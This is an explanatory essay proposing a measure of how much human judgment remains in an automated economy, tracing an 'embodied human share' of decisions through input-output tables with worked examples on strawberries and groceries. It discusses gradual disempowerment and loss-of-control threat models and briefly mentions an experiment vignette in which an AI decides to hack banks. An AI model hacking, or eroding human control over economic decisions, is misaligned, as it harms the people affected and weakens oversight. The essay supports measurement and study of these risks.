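# Measuring how much human judgment remains in an automated economy

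## Why anyone would count human decisions across supply chains

Economists use input-output analysis to work out how much energy, carbon or labor went into a product across its whole supply chain. More recently, researchers studying the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have called for ways to measure how much control people keep over economic decisions. Combining the two would mean estimating the share of decisions behind a product, or in an entire economy, that people made rather than left to AI. The estimate would cover whole supply chains because the business selling a product makes only some of the decisions behind it.

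### A box of strawberries

When an American supermarket sells a box of strawberries, someone has put the fruit out that morning, someone works the till, and a manager is on duty. Anyone surveying who runs the shop would correctly record that people do.

The number of boxes on the shelf depends on an order, though, and in many chains software now works out how much to order. Albertsons, one of the largest US grocers, finished installing an AI system in its produce departments in January 2023 and then extended it to meat and seafood in more than 2,200 stores, according to Chain Store Age's *Albertsons deploys AI based replenishment across all fresh departments*. The system's maker, Afresh, puts the orders its platform placed in one year for shelf-stable goods alone at more than 320 million. In the warehouse, Albertsons workers use another AI program to judge whether a pallet of strawberries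 is good enough to accept, an example that Wells (2026) gives in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*

The fruit also had to be shipped. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large freight company, uses hundreds of connected AI agents, which are systems that can take actions through tools, such as placing an order or sending a message. They handle pricing, orders, appointments and the matching of loads to carriers. A price quote takes 32 seconds and an order takes 90. According to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*, one agent takes a price from an AI pricing engine and sends it to the customer, and another decides whether a shipment gets a whole truck or shares one. Walmart uses AI to work out how to reroute stock before a storm, according to Garland's *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (2026).

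The box is a composite. No published account follows one shipment through all of these systems, and people remain in several of the links. Albertsons' meat counters receive recommendations. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* describes a comparable tool for food distributors, which drafts purchase orders from suppliers' documents and lets staff review each draft. That tool's work is closer to typing than to deciding. Still, all of this software is on the market or in daily use, and a survey of the shop would miss most of it.

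### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to care whether humans still make these decisions. It describes how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

1. The economy serves people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that it will. A shopper in a rich country can count on finding coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a complicated system going, mostly out of self-interest, and because the shopper has money, usually from doing useful work.
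2. People steer this system partly on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and choices about where to work. The larger influence is implicit. Production needs human labor and human thinking, so human preferences enter at almost every step without anyone arranging it.
3. AI could replace both. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work, while AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that delegate.
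4. As the need for people falls, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike threatens an employer less when AI can do the work, and workers without wages have less to spend as consumers.
5. The economy can then drift away from what people want. Economic power also shapes politics and culture, so the drift can spread, and it may become impossible to reverse.

Nobody in this story has to intend the outcome, and the AI systems need not disobey anyone.

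*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) provides some evidence on the third step. It used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which teams try to run a small supply chain at low cost. One coordinated team of AI agents, built on an open model from 2025, finished with total costs 67 percent below those of student teams at Georgia Tech. Students are not professional buyers, and the game leaves out most of what makes purchasing hard. But much stronger models have appeared since, and a manager who saw even a fraction of that saving would find it hard to keep ordering by hand.

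People may not notice their part in economic decisions shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of the outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay prosperous and economic growth hides the shift. The shift may also be hard to notice because each step is small. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the loss as the compounding effect of local, often rational delegations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces the decline may go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

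The grocer and the freight company each have good reasons to automate, the grocer its ordering and the freight company its quotes, but neither can see from its own books how far automation has gone elsewhere. If the harm comes from many such choices accumulating, someone has to count the decisions people still make across the whole supply chain.

A low count of human decisions would not by itself show that people had been disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. A high count could also overstate how much human judgment remains. INFORMS's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* describes employees who follow an algorithm's recommendation because that feels safer than challenging it.

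### The call for metrics

Kulveit and colleagues list measurement as one of four kinds of response. They want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP as well as labor's, treating AI as a category separate from both labor and capital. They also want metrics of human control over economic decisions, and suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centered industries. They concede that detection is hard, partly because there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people.

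Their own paper states that people have so far delegated only a small amount of economic choice to algorithms and that human decisions guide most activity. That was probably right in January 2025, but there was no count to cite for it, and two years later there is still none to show how much has changed.

The first of their suggested metrics comes close to what we would need for the strawberries, but it works company by company. The grocer's answer covers the grocer's own decisions and leaves out those of the freight company, the distributor and the grower. This would hardly matter for a closed economy as a whole, since one could add up every industry's decisions directly. It matters for questions about a particular product, what households buy, or a country that imports much of what it consumes and so relies on decisions made by foreign firms. Answering those questions requires connecting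 each purchase to the activity behind it.

### What an input-output table does

An input-output table is a grid that lists every industry down the side as a seller and across the top as a buyer. Each cell holds the value of what one industry bought from another in a given year. The column for trucking, for example, shows how much that industry spent on each of its inputs, such as diesel, repair work and insurance.

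Economists call these purchases intermediate inputs, goods and services that one business buys from another and uses up in production. Additional columns record final demand, which covers purchases by households, governments, investors and foreign buyers. Strawberries, for example, are final demand when a family buys them but an intermediate input when a jam factory does.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis and received the Nobel Prize for it in 1973. National statistical agencies compile input-output tables as part of the accounts that produce GDP. Some tables link many countries, which lets researchers follow a disturbance across borders, as *Cascading Impacts of the USA–China Trade War on Global Oilseed Supply Chain* (2026) does for oilseeds.

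Since the 1970s, researchers have used the same tables to trace things other than money. The embodied energy of a jar of jam is all the energy that went into making it. This includes the gas that heats the jam factory's kettles, the energy the glassworks used to make the jar, the diesel that carried sand to the glassworks, the energy used to produce that diesel, and so on up the supply chain. The contributions eventually shrink toward zero, so the sum is finite. This accounting method assigns energy use far up the chain to the person who finally buys the jam. Embodied carbon works the same way. Besides the table, the analyst needs one number for each industry, which is the energy it uses (or the carbon it emits) per dollar of output.

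The proposal is to apply the same accounting to decisions instead of energy. It would count only consequential decisions, meaning choices among real alternatives that commit resources or affect people above some stated threshold. Each decision would be weighted, perhaps by the money it commits. An industry's human share is then the weighted fraction of its own decisions that people made. A product's embodied human share is the same fraction for all the decisions behind it, including those of its suppliers and their suppliers.

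The shop's own human share can be far from the embodied human share of the box, as an invented example shows. Suppose the decisions behind the strawberries carry 100 points of weight. The shop accounts for 20 points, and people made all of those decisions. Freight and distribution account for 30 points, with 6 from human decisions. The growers and everyone behind them account for the remaining 50, with 24 from human decisions. The shop's own human share is 1, while the embodied human share of the box is (20 + 6 + 24) / 100, or 0.5.

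The analogy with energy is imperfect because every industry can meter its energy in joules, while decisions have no natural unit and mostly go unrecorded. The tables also use industry averages, so a grocer with a human buyer and a rival with an AI buyer would get the same score if both were classified as "food stores".

### Three figures that resemble it

Several existing or proposed statistics sound as if they already measure human control. They would respond quite differently if a supermarket handed its ordering to an AI agent and kept its staff.

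| Measure | What it counts | Effect of the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | Pay as a fraction of national income | Almost none while the staff stay on the payroll |
| Rate of AI adoption | People or firms that use AI | Up by one firm, if it was not already a user |
| AI share of GDP | The part of economic value credited to AI | Up by roughly the price of the software |
| Human share of decisions | The weighted fraction of decisions that people made | Down by the weight of the orders |

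Labor's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 percent of US GDP, measures how much goes to workers, not how much they decide. It includes the wages of a warehouse worker who follows directions on a screen as well as those of the manager who used to give the directions. The share can also fall for reasons that have little to do with control, as when a factory buys welding robots but people still choose what it builds.

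Adoption rates measure how widely AI is used. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), for example, draws on company data such as Claude usage per 100,000 working-age people and generative-AI adopters per 1,000. These figures are good for comparing countries, but they count a shop where somebody tidies up memos with a chatbot as an adopter, just like DashMart, the delivery company DoorDash's own chain of stores. At DashMart, AI software handles 90 percent of purchasing and employees deal with the exceptions it flags, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). The 90 percent figure is much closer to a measure of how much human judgment remains, but it covers only one kind of decision at one company.

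The AI share of GDP is hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that national accounts include AI in wider categories such as software, semiconductors and IT services, and that it is often impossible to identify the services that incorporate it. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) adds that an AI system that improves work without changing headcount or capital often doesn't appear in the statistics at all. Better accounts would help with both problems, but they would still measure money. An agent that set a million freight prices for a few cents apiece would add almost nothing to GDP, whereas a new data center adds a great deal even if people made every decision to build it. When machine judgment is cheap, it can have far more influence than its monetary value suggests, so the AI share of GDP could stay small while the human share of decisions collapsed.

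### What nobody has yet published

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a series that joins data on decisions to input-output tables. Two recent papers come close. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) assembles global statistics on AI investment, AI adoption, robots and data center electricity use, but acknowledges that it lacks the sector-level data needed to track people overriding or appealing automated decisions. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) looks at how often AI agents consult a human at each tier of a simulated supply chain. The agents generally consulted people more at the upstream tiers, further from the customer. Looking only at the seller in that chain would have underestimated human involvement, the reverse of the mistake with the strawberries, so the seller's own human share can mislead in either direction.

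It is an open question whether the tables that trace energy and carbon through supply chains could also trace human judgment accurately enough to show a gradual loss of human influence. The tables already exist, but they would need a figure for each industry that is still missing, the share of its consequential decisions that people still make, to use in place of its energy use.

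## Defining a consequential decision and who made it

A statistician measuring how much human judgment remains in the economy would need a rule for what to count as a decision. Suppose software has taken over the job of keeping a store's produce section stocked. It forecasts that the store will sell 41 boxes of strawberries on Thursday, settles on 40 boxes from one of two growers, and sends the order. Depending on the rule, these steps could count as one decision, three, or none.

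### Decisions, tasks, actions and computations

The forecast is a computation, because it turns sales data into a number without committing anyone to anything. Keeping the section stocked is a task, which may involve dozens of choices or hardly any. Sending the order is an action, because it changes something outside the computer. The decision is choosing 40 boxes rather than 30, and one grower rather than the other.

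A decision therefore needs real alternatives and someone or something that selects among them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes decision-making as the capacity to select and initiate behavior by comparing expected values, or by some other criterion. A motion-sensitive light switch hardly qualifies, because it has one fixed response to one stimulus. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a business that settles in advance which payment cards it accepts has made the decision itself, and the machine that rejects a card only applies it. But if a lettings platform's software weighs an applicant's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behavior before blocking a lease, the outcome depends on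 an evaluation that no person carried out.

Whether a model's output counts as a consequential decision also depends on the setting. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) treats a model's answer to a single query as agent behavior only when it forms part of an unfolding task, an interaction or a consequential setting. For example, the output "Order 40 boxes" leads to a purchase if someone has connected the model to the ordering system, but not in a test.

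A good definition still leaves open how finely to divide the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist's work in five steps: defining a business question, fetching data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. The data scientist does the first and last by hand. AI does the middle three in one run, and the data scientist checks only the drafted report. A person therefore did or checked three of the five steps, but took part in every task the worker sees (the question, the checked report and the presentation). A firm can widen the gap between these two counts by handing the AI more steps without adding checks, and records kept by task would still show a person in every one.

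Counting commitments avoids most of this problem. A commitment is the point at which a choice ties up money or goods, or changes someone's prospects. The strawberry order then counts as one decision, and the steps that led to it, including the forecast and any software that narrowed the list of growers, are part of that decision and matter only for working out who made it. No statistical agency has adopted this proposal. But the ICO's *What is ADM?* gives a good reason to identify the decision first, since an organization that misidentifies it can easily misjudge whether a person had a meaningful part in it.

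### Setting a threshold

Legislators have already defined consequential decisions, though for a narrower purpose. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about people's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It leaves out routine scheduling, customer service triage, advertising and search. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In the UK, the ICO asks whether a decision has a legal effect on someone or a similarly significant one, such as the automatic refusal of credit. It notes that the same decision can be significant for one person and trivial for another.

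Both tests exist to protect individuals, so neither would cover deals between businesses, such as the strawberry order, a freight quote or a factory's choice of steel supplier. A measure of the whole economy has to include these deals, so its threshold should depend on the money involved as well as the effect on people. A decision might count as consequential if it commits more than $1,000 or changes someone's access to anything on Colorado's list.

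Reversibility should count as well. A hotel booking with free cancellation commits almost nothing until the deadline passes. Deleting the only copy of a customer database commits no money but may be impossible to undo. One could handle both cases by counting a decision if restoring the earlier position would cost more than the same $1,000.

A money threshold can badly distort the measured human share of decisions if it applies to one decision at a time. An agent might change 100,000 prices in a month with $3 at stake in each, while a manager reprices one product line with $300,000 at stake. Any threshold between $3 and $300,000 would count only the manager's decision, although the total at stake is the same. Software tends to make many small choices where people make a few large ones, so the human share would come out too high. It would be safer to apply the threshold to the total at stake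 in all the decisions that one person or system makes under the same instructions in a month.

The amount at stake in a decision is a better figure to record than the amount spent, because the amount spent leaves out refusals. When a bank turns down a $20,000 loan, it spends nothing, but the applicant still goes without $20,000.

### Weighting a month of decisions

The decision weight is how much each decision adds to the total. The choice of weight can matter more than any of the data. Suppose that in one month a firm's AI agents make 1,000 decisions, which together cost $10 to make and commit $900,000. Its staff make 10, which together cost $500 in working time and commit $600,000. The staff's share is about 1% if all decisions count equally, 40% if they are weighted by the money they commit, and 98% if they are weighted by what they cost to make.

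| Weight | Agents | Staff | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Cost of making them | $10 | $500 | 98% |
| Money committed | $900,000 | $600,000 | 40% |

A journalist could report that people make almost none of this firm's decisions, the firm could reply that they make nearly all of them, and both statements would be true.

Counting decisions treats a $900 order and a $60,000 contract as equal, so the result depends on how often the software acts. If the firm told its agents to split each large order into seven small ones, the human share would drop from 1 percent to 0.14 percent, even though the agents would buy the same goods for the same money. Counting makes more sense for decisions about people. A thousand benefit claims affect a thousand households, and a household with a small claim may need the money more than one with a large claim. The count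 also gives a rough idea of whether people could check the machines' work, since someone who has time to think about ten decisions a month may not have time for a thousand.

Cost weighting appeals to accountants because payrolls and software bills already exist. It measures the effort that goes into deciding. An agent's decision here costs a cent and an employee's costs $50, so the agents barely count, just as they would in the AI share of GDP. Suppose the staff hand over five of their ten decisions, along with half the money they commit. The human share by cost falls only from 98 to 96 percent, while the share by money committed falls from 40 to 20 percent. Slower work even raises the human share by cost, which would reach 99 percent if the staff took twice as long over their original ten decisions.

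Money committed is the measure closest to what most people would mean by control of a business, and it fits the input-output table, which also records purchases in dollars. But it can mislead too. If the directors bought a $50 million warehouse, that month's human share would jump from 40 to 98 percent, with no change in who handled ordinary purchasing. A decision to drop a safety check may save only a few dollars and put hundreds of people at risk, yet this measure would give it little weight. When a director approves a $900,000 budget and agents then spend it, counting both decisions would count the same dollars twice. It seems best to record the dollars at the point where a person or agent chooses what to buy, and then consider whether the director's approval deserves part of the credit.

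It seems best to weight decisions in dealings between businesses mainly by the money at stake, and to count decisions about individuals separately. Combining the two measures would mean putting a dollar value on a denied visa or a lost place at school, and readers would learn more from seeing both numbers.

### A scale of human authorship

People and software usually share the work of making a decision, but the 40 percent figure was calculated as if one or the other made each decision alone. Suppose a closer look at the same firm shows five arrangements, ranging from a person who chooses without help to one who only wrote a rule.

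| What the person does | Money committed this way | Human share if this row and those above it count as human |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses unaided | $350,000 | 23% |
| Chooses from an AI's shortlist | $250,000 | 40% |
| Approves an AI's recommendation | $400,000 | 67% |
| Holds a veto but does not use it | $300,000 | 87% |
| Sets a standing rule | $200,000 | 100% |

The same records could therefore give a human share anywhere from 23 to 100 percent, depending on the definition used. A published figure would mean little unless the definition was published with it.

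The rows are ordered by how close the person is to the particular purchase, which is only loosely related to how much influence the person has. If software cuts a list of 200 suppliers to three and a buyer picks one, the buyer has made a choice but ruled out only two suppliers, while the software ruled out 197. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, software that ranks or constrains the options can "materially influence" a decision even when a person makes the final pick. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further, arguing that much of AI ethics treats the set of options as given and so overlooks how AI helps to form it. The supplier counts exaggerate the software's part, since any competent buyer would have dismissed most of the 197 at a glance. It would be more useful to know how often the software removes the supplier the buyer would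 have preferred, and whether buyers ever look beyond the shortlist.

Approval covers an even wider range. At one end, a manager studies a recommendation, compares it with other evidence and sometimes turns it down. At the other end, a person rubber-stamps it, giving formal approval without the time, information or freedom to refuse. Regulators in several places have tried to distinguish the two. California's rules, described in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, require a reviewer to know how to use the software's output, to review it, and to have the authority to change the decision. Colorado adds that the reviewer must not default to the system's output. UK guidance requires active review before a decision takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). That guidance was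 still a draft in August 2026, and it will be followed by a code that courts must take into account.

A veto that nobody uses is harder to judge. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a simple model of how the freedom to say no can wear away. The quantity ε is the fraction of a person's behavior that follows an AI's advice. After each round of advice it changes as follows:

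ε (next round) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η stands for how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and δ for how fast reliance fades. With invented values of 0.10 for η and 0.02 for δ, someone who starts out following none of the advice follows 60 percent of it after ten rounds, and the fraction levels off at 83 percent, even though the person can still veto the advice throughout. Oberman gives the example of a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone. The equation is deliberately oversimplified, and Oberman does not fit it to data from real workplaces, but it does explain why having the right to refuse on day one is a poor guide to whether someone will use it in year three.

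An unused veto can also mean that the person is content. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished direct control, in which people make a choice themselves, from effective power, in which others may make it but do so in line with what those people would have chosen "and because of it". Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, notes that existing measures used in development tend to cover control and neglect effective power. By Sen's definition, a manager who never uses a veto still has effective power if the agent's orders would shift toward local growers when the manager began to prefer them, but not if the orders merely happen to match the manager's taste.

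### Three ways to assign credit

The simplest principle is to credit whoever performed the choice. Ordering systems already log which account sent each order, and the principle matches common intuition in some cases. In experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI, one of which told the other to make money. The one given the instruction independently decided to hack into banks, and participants assigned it more causality and blame, whether it was the human or the AI. But intuition is also biased. When the AI explicitly ordered a person to hack bank accounts, participants still held the person more responsible than the AI. The log is also unreliable in offices, where a human assistant may type in an order that software chose, or a software agent may send one that a buyer dictated.

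A better principle is to attribute a decision to whoever's removal would have changed the outcome. Oberman defines an AI's power in roughly this way, as the furthest its messages could move events from the course they would have taken without it. Applying this to business decisions requires specifying exactly what to remove. If an order cannot go out without a manager's signature, removing the manager stops the order, so the manager appears decisive. A fairer test is to keep the signature but replace the manager's judgment with an automatic yes, then see whether the outcome changes.

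The removal test fails when two contributors would have made the same choice. If the buyer and the AI would each have ordered 40 boxes, removing either one leaves the order at 40, so neither gets any credit. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a similar problem in ethics. Under a common definition, people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, and when this definition is applied to group decisions, often nobody is responsible.

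Dividing the credit avoids that gap. The standard tool is the Shapley value, which economists designed to divide a financial surplus that several producers created together. Each contributor receives the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined (*From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, 2021).

Suppose a store would repeat last week's produce order unless a buyer or an AI changed it. The buyer alone would find changes worth $60, the AI alone would find changes worth $80, and together they find changes worth $100.

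1. If the buyer goes first, the buyer adds $60 and the AI then adds $40.
2. If the AI goes first, it adds $80 and the buyer then adds $20.
3. The buyer's average is ($60 + $20) / 2 = $40, and the AI's is ($40 + $80) / 2 = $60.

The buyer therefore gets 40 percent of the credit. If v is the value that each combination produces, and doing nothing produces zero, the buyer's share is ½ × v(buyer) + ½ × [v(both) − v(AI)]. The two shares always add up to the whole. Under removal, the store would lose $20 without the buyer and $40 without the AI, so the method credits neither of them with the remaining $40 of the $100. If either could have found all $100 alone, removal would give neither any credit, while the Shapley value would give each half.

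*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a Shapley-based division has another property that an indicator would need: a contributor's share never falls when its influence rises. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that whoever contributes most to a task may get most of the blame, which can seem unfair. That counts against using the method to punish people, but an index of influence should give larger shares to those who contribute more. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) cites another objection, Cooper's 1968 argument that a group's moral responsibility does not always divide among its members. The same paper describes how Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which several parties, acting one after another, cause a loss that a court must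 divide. The shares in a statistical index need even less justification than a court's, since they can be a bookkeeping convention that doesn't determine anyone's guilt.

The Shapley value can credit people for work they could have done but didn't. Suppose a manager could find $60 of improvements alone but approves the AI's suggested orders, worth $80, without reading them. The Shapley value averages the $60 the manager could find alone and the $0 the manager adds to the AI's $80, so the manager gets $30 of credit. For the manager's value alone, the analyst has to enter what the manager actually does in the process. Without a recommendation to approve, the manager does nothing, so the $60 becomes $0 and the credit is zero.

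Nobody could do this calculation for every purchase in an economy, because it requires knowing what each contributor would have done without the others, and ten contributors can form 1,024 combinations. A practical scheme might use logs to sort purchases into the five rows of the scale, then rerun a small sample from each row without the person's judgment and again without the AI. The row's score would be the average Shapley share in its sample. Until someone does that, any score for a row, such as 0.5 for an approval, is a guess.

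### Old rules and fast approvals

Suppose a store's system still follows a rule that a buyer, who has since left, entered seven years ago to order 60 cases of strawberries whenever stock falls below 20. The log attributes each order to the software that placed it. Under the removal test, the decision is the buyer's, because the buyer picked both numbers, and the ICO's payment-card example supports that reading. Sen's test gives a less comfortable result, because nobody's current wishes affect the order. Even if every manager in the store now wanted fewer strawberries, the system would keep ordering 60 cases until one of them remembered the rule and changed it.

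It would be reasonable to credit people with the orders if someone has reviewed the rule within a stated period, perhaps a year. After that, the money spent on them could be counted separately, under decisions with no current author. An instruction to an AI agent to "keep produce fresh and limit waste" differs from a standing rule because it sets a goal and leaves the quantity, supplier and timing to the agent, so most of the credit for those orders should go to the AI.

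A manager who approves 400 AI purchase recommendations an hour has nine seconds for each. The log attributes every purchase to a human. Replacing the manager's judgment with automatic approval would probably change nothing, although an auditor would have to confirm that by planting some bad recommendations. By the definitions above, this is rubber-stamping, and the manager's credit should be close to zero.

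The manager might review some cases more carefully than the average time suggests. Spending three minutes on each of eight doubtful cases would still leave five and a half seconds for each of the other 392. Only those eight should be credited to a human. The ICO similarly holds that occasional spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without meaningful human involvement.

Employers seem to misjudge how much of their hiring is automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers said their recruitment software supported decisions and hiring managers made them, but the evidence the regulator saw suggested otherwise. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicks on each rejection, the regulator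 classes the red ones as solely automated. The successful candidates received human judgment, so a single hiring round can belong in two rows of the scale. A survey that only asked firms whether a person makes the final decision would probably overstate the human share, perhaps by a lot.

Critics of California's rules worry that companies will learn to supply the bare minimum of human involvement. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency answers that a reviewer must analyze the software's output, which includes devoting the necessary time and resources. The agency doesn't specify how much time is necessary. Whether nine seconds is enough depends on the decision, and it sometimes might be for a $900 reorder of a familiar product.

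Software made choices long before modern AI, and whether those choices count as human or automated affects the whole series. A wholesaler might use a fixed formula to buy $200,000 of stock a month in 2015, then replace the formula with an AI agent in 2026. If the formula's orders count as human, the human share falls in 2026. If they count as automated, the share was already low and the replacement doesn't change it. The ICO says that automated decision-making need not involve AI, so for data protection purposes older software can count too.

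To measure human influence, it is better to classify software by whether someone chose the outcome it produces. A buyer who writes the rule "when stock falls below 20, order 60" has chosen the outcome. When a bank fits a scoring formula to old loan records, it chooses a method, but nobody there decides to refuse a particular applicant. The reorder formula therefore belongs with standing rules, and the scoring formula belongs with automated decisions even if it is simple. Because many systems mix the two, a published series should show older software separately from AI, so that readers can see how much of a decline in human influence came from AI and how much predated it.

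### Whether the developers' judgment counts

The people who develop an AI model try to shape its values as well as its abilities. An agent may refuse to bribe a supplier because those developers wanted it to. Should some of the credit for its decisions go to them?

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues for yes, on the grounds that AI systems receive their intentions from outside and their output is therefore primarily the result of design decisions. Developers build in even the randomness, and manufacturers and operators correct systems that do not serve their purpose. The removal test lends some support, because different developers would have produced a model with different tendencies, which could affect millions of purchases. The law sometimes holds developers responsible too. When a covered AI system contributes to unlawful discrimination,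 Colorado's statute divides liability between its developer and the business using it according to their relative fault, though the developer is liable only for uses that it intended or provided for.

One argument against attributing an AI's decisions to its developers is that they often could not have known what it would decide. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an agent that plans a poetry reading and makes choices along the way that no human made, and concludes that the simplest description is that the AI decided. Chai and Railton point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers took human input away. The developers built the learning process, but they did not choose the moves and could not have found many of them. This is true whether or not the program is deterministic. The ICO rejects designers' input as meaningful involvement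 on practical grounds, because designers finish their work long before any actual decision and so cannot alter a particular outcome.

The case against seems stronger for this purpose. Developers may well have had views about bribery, but they had none about whether a store in Boise should order 40 boxes or 50. Their influence limits what the agent will do but leaves the choice open within those limits. *AI Narrative Breakdown* restricts its claim to systems short of artificial general intelligence, and the claim gets weaker as agents take on longer jobs with vaguer instructions.

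Counting the developers would also make the measure useless. People designed every AI system or the systems that produced it, so the invented firm would score 100 percent both today and after dismissing its entire staff. A lathe reflects its designer's judgment, but we don't credit the designer with choosing what to make on it. The same should apply to a trained model, whether or not the national accounts treat it as capital.

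The developers' influence could still be important. If one company's model placed a third of all freight orders, a few hundred employees would have shaped choices across an entire industry, and the firms using the model might have little say in how. That is human control, but it is very concentrated, and adding it to the choices of shopkeepers and buyers would hide the concentration. Reporting it on a separate line would avoid this. As an exception, the main figure could include cases where a developer's fixed rule settles the outcome, such as a ban on selling a particular chemical. People chose that outcome in advance, so it belongs with the other standing rules, on the same condition that somebody still reviews the rule.

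## Tracing human decisions through an input-output table

Once a statistician has settled what counts as a decision and who made it, they need only two figures for each industry: w, the weighted number of decisions per dollar of output, and h, the human share of those decisions. An input-output table then links the industries.

This example uses an invented economy with three industries: digital services, logistics and groceries. It leaves out farms to keep the arithmetic simple. For every dollar of output, logistics firms spend 20 cents on digital services, while grocers spend 10 cents on digital services and 50 cents on logistics. The rest of each dollar pays for wages, profits and taxes.

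| Industry | Weighted decisions per dollar of output (w) | Human share (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 10 | 0.2 |
| Logistics | 4 | 0.5 |
| Groceries | 4 | 0.9 |

We can measure w in dollars at stake or as a plain count, and that choice can change the answer a great deal, as in the example of the firm with 1,000 agent decisions. But the scale of w doesn't matter, since dividing every w by a thousand would not change the human share of any product.

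### From purchases to total output

Economists use the letter A for a table of inputs per dollar of output. Rows are again sellers and columns are buyers. Each cell is the amount the buying industry spent on the selling industry's products, divided by the buying industry's total output.

| A | Digital services | Logistics | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
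| Groceries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a household buys one dollar's worth of groceries.

1. Grocers produce $1.00 of output.
2. To do so, they buy $0.50 of logistics and $0.10 of digital services.
3. To supply that $0.50, logistics firms buy 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.10 of digital services.
4. Digital services firms buy nothing from anyone, so the chain stops.

The household's dollar has therefore called for $1.00 of output from grocers, $0.50 from logistics firms and $0.20 from digital services firms.

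Matrix multiplication does this for every product at once. A gives the purchases from direct suppliers, A × A (written A²) gives the purchases from their suppliers, and so on. Adding them all up, along with the product itself, gives the Leontief inverse:

L = I + A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and represents the product itself. The short form on the right follows from the fact that everything an industry produces goes either to other businesses or to final buyers. If x is the list of industry outputs and y is the list of final purchases, then x = Ax + y, so (I − A)x = y and x = (I − A)⁻¹y. The two forms of L agree as long as the later terms shrink toward zero. They do when every industry spends less on inputs than it earns from sales, because some of each dollar then goes to wages and profits at every step.

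| L | Digital services | Logistics | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logistics | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Groceries | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The groceries column contains the three figures from the household's dollar.

A supply chain with three industries and no loops can be traced without a matrix, but real supply chains have loops. For example, power stations need water, water needs pipes, and making pipes takes electricity. Kitzes (2013), in *An Introduction to Environmentally-Extended Input-Output Analysis*, illustrates the method with a small table in which agriculture and manufacturing buy from themselves and from each other. One dollar of farm products for final buyers requires $2.67 of farm output and $0.80 of manufacturing, or $3.47 in total. An analyst who counted only the product and its direct suppliers would find $1.75, about half of the total. Going back one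 more step would bring the figure to $2.27, about two-thirds. Kitzes calls the shortfall truncation error. The matrix inverse avoids it by including every step, and calculating the inverse doesn't require supplier lists from individual companies.

### The embodied human share

L_jk is the output that industry j must produce for one dollar of product k. Multiplying it by w_j gives the weighted decisions that industry j contributes, and multiplying again by h_j gives the human ones. The embodied human share of product k is the second total divided by the first:

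S_k = Σ_j h_j w_j L_jk / Σ_j w_j L_jk

The symbol Σ_j means "add up over all industries". For groceries, the sum looks like this:

| Industry | Output needed for $1 of groceries | Weighted decisions | Of which human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | $0.20 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Logistics | $0.50 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Groceries | $1.00 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Total | | 8 | 5.0 |

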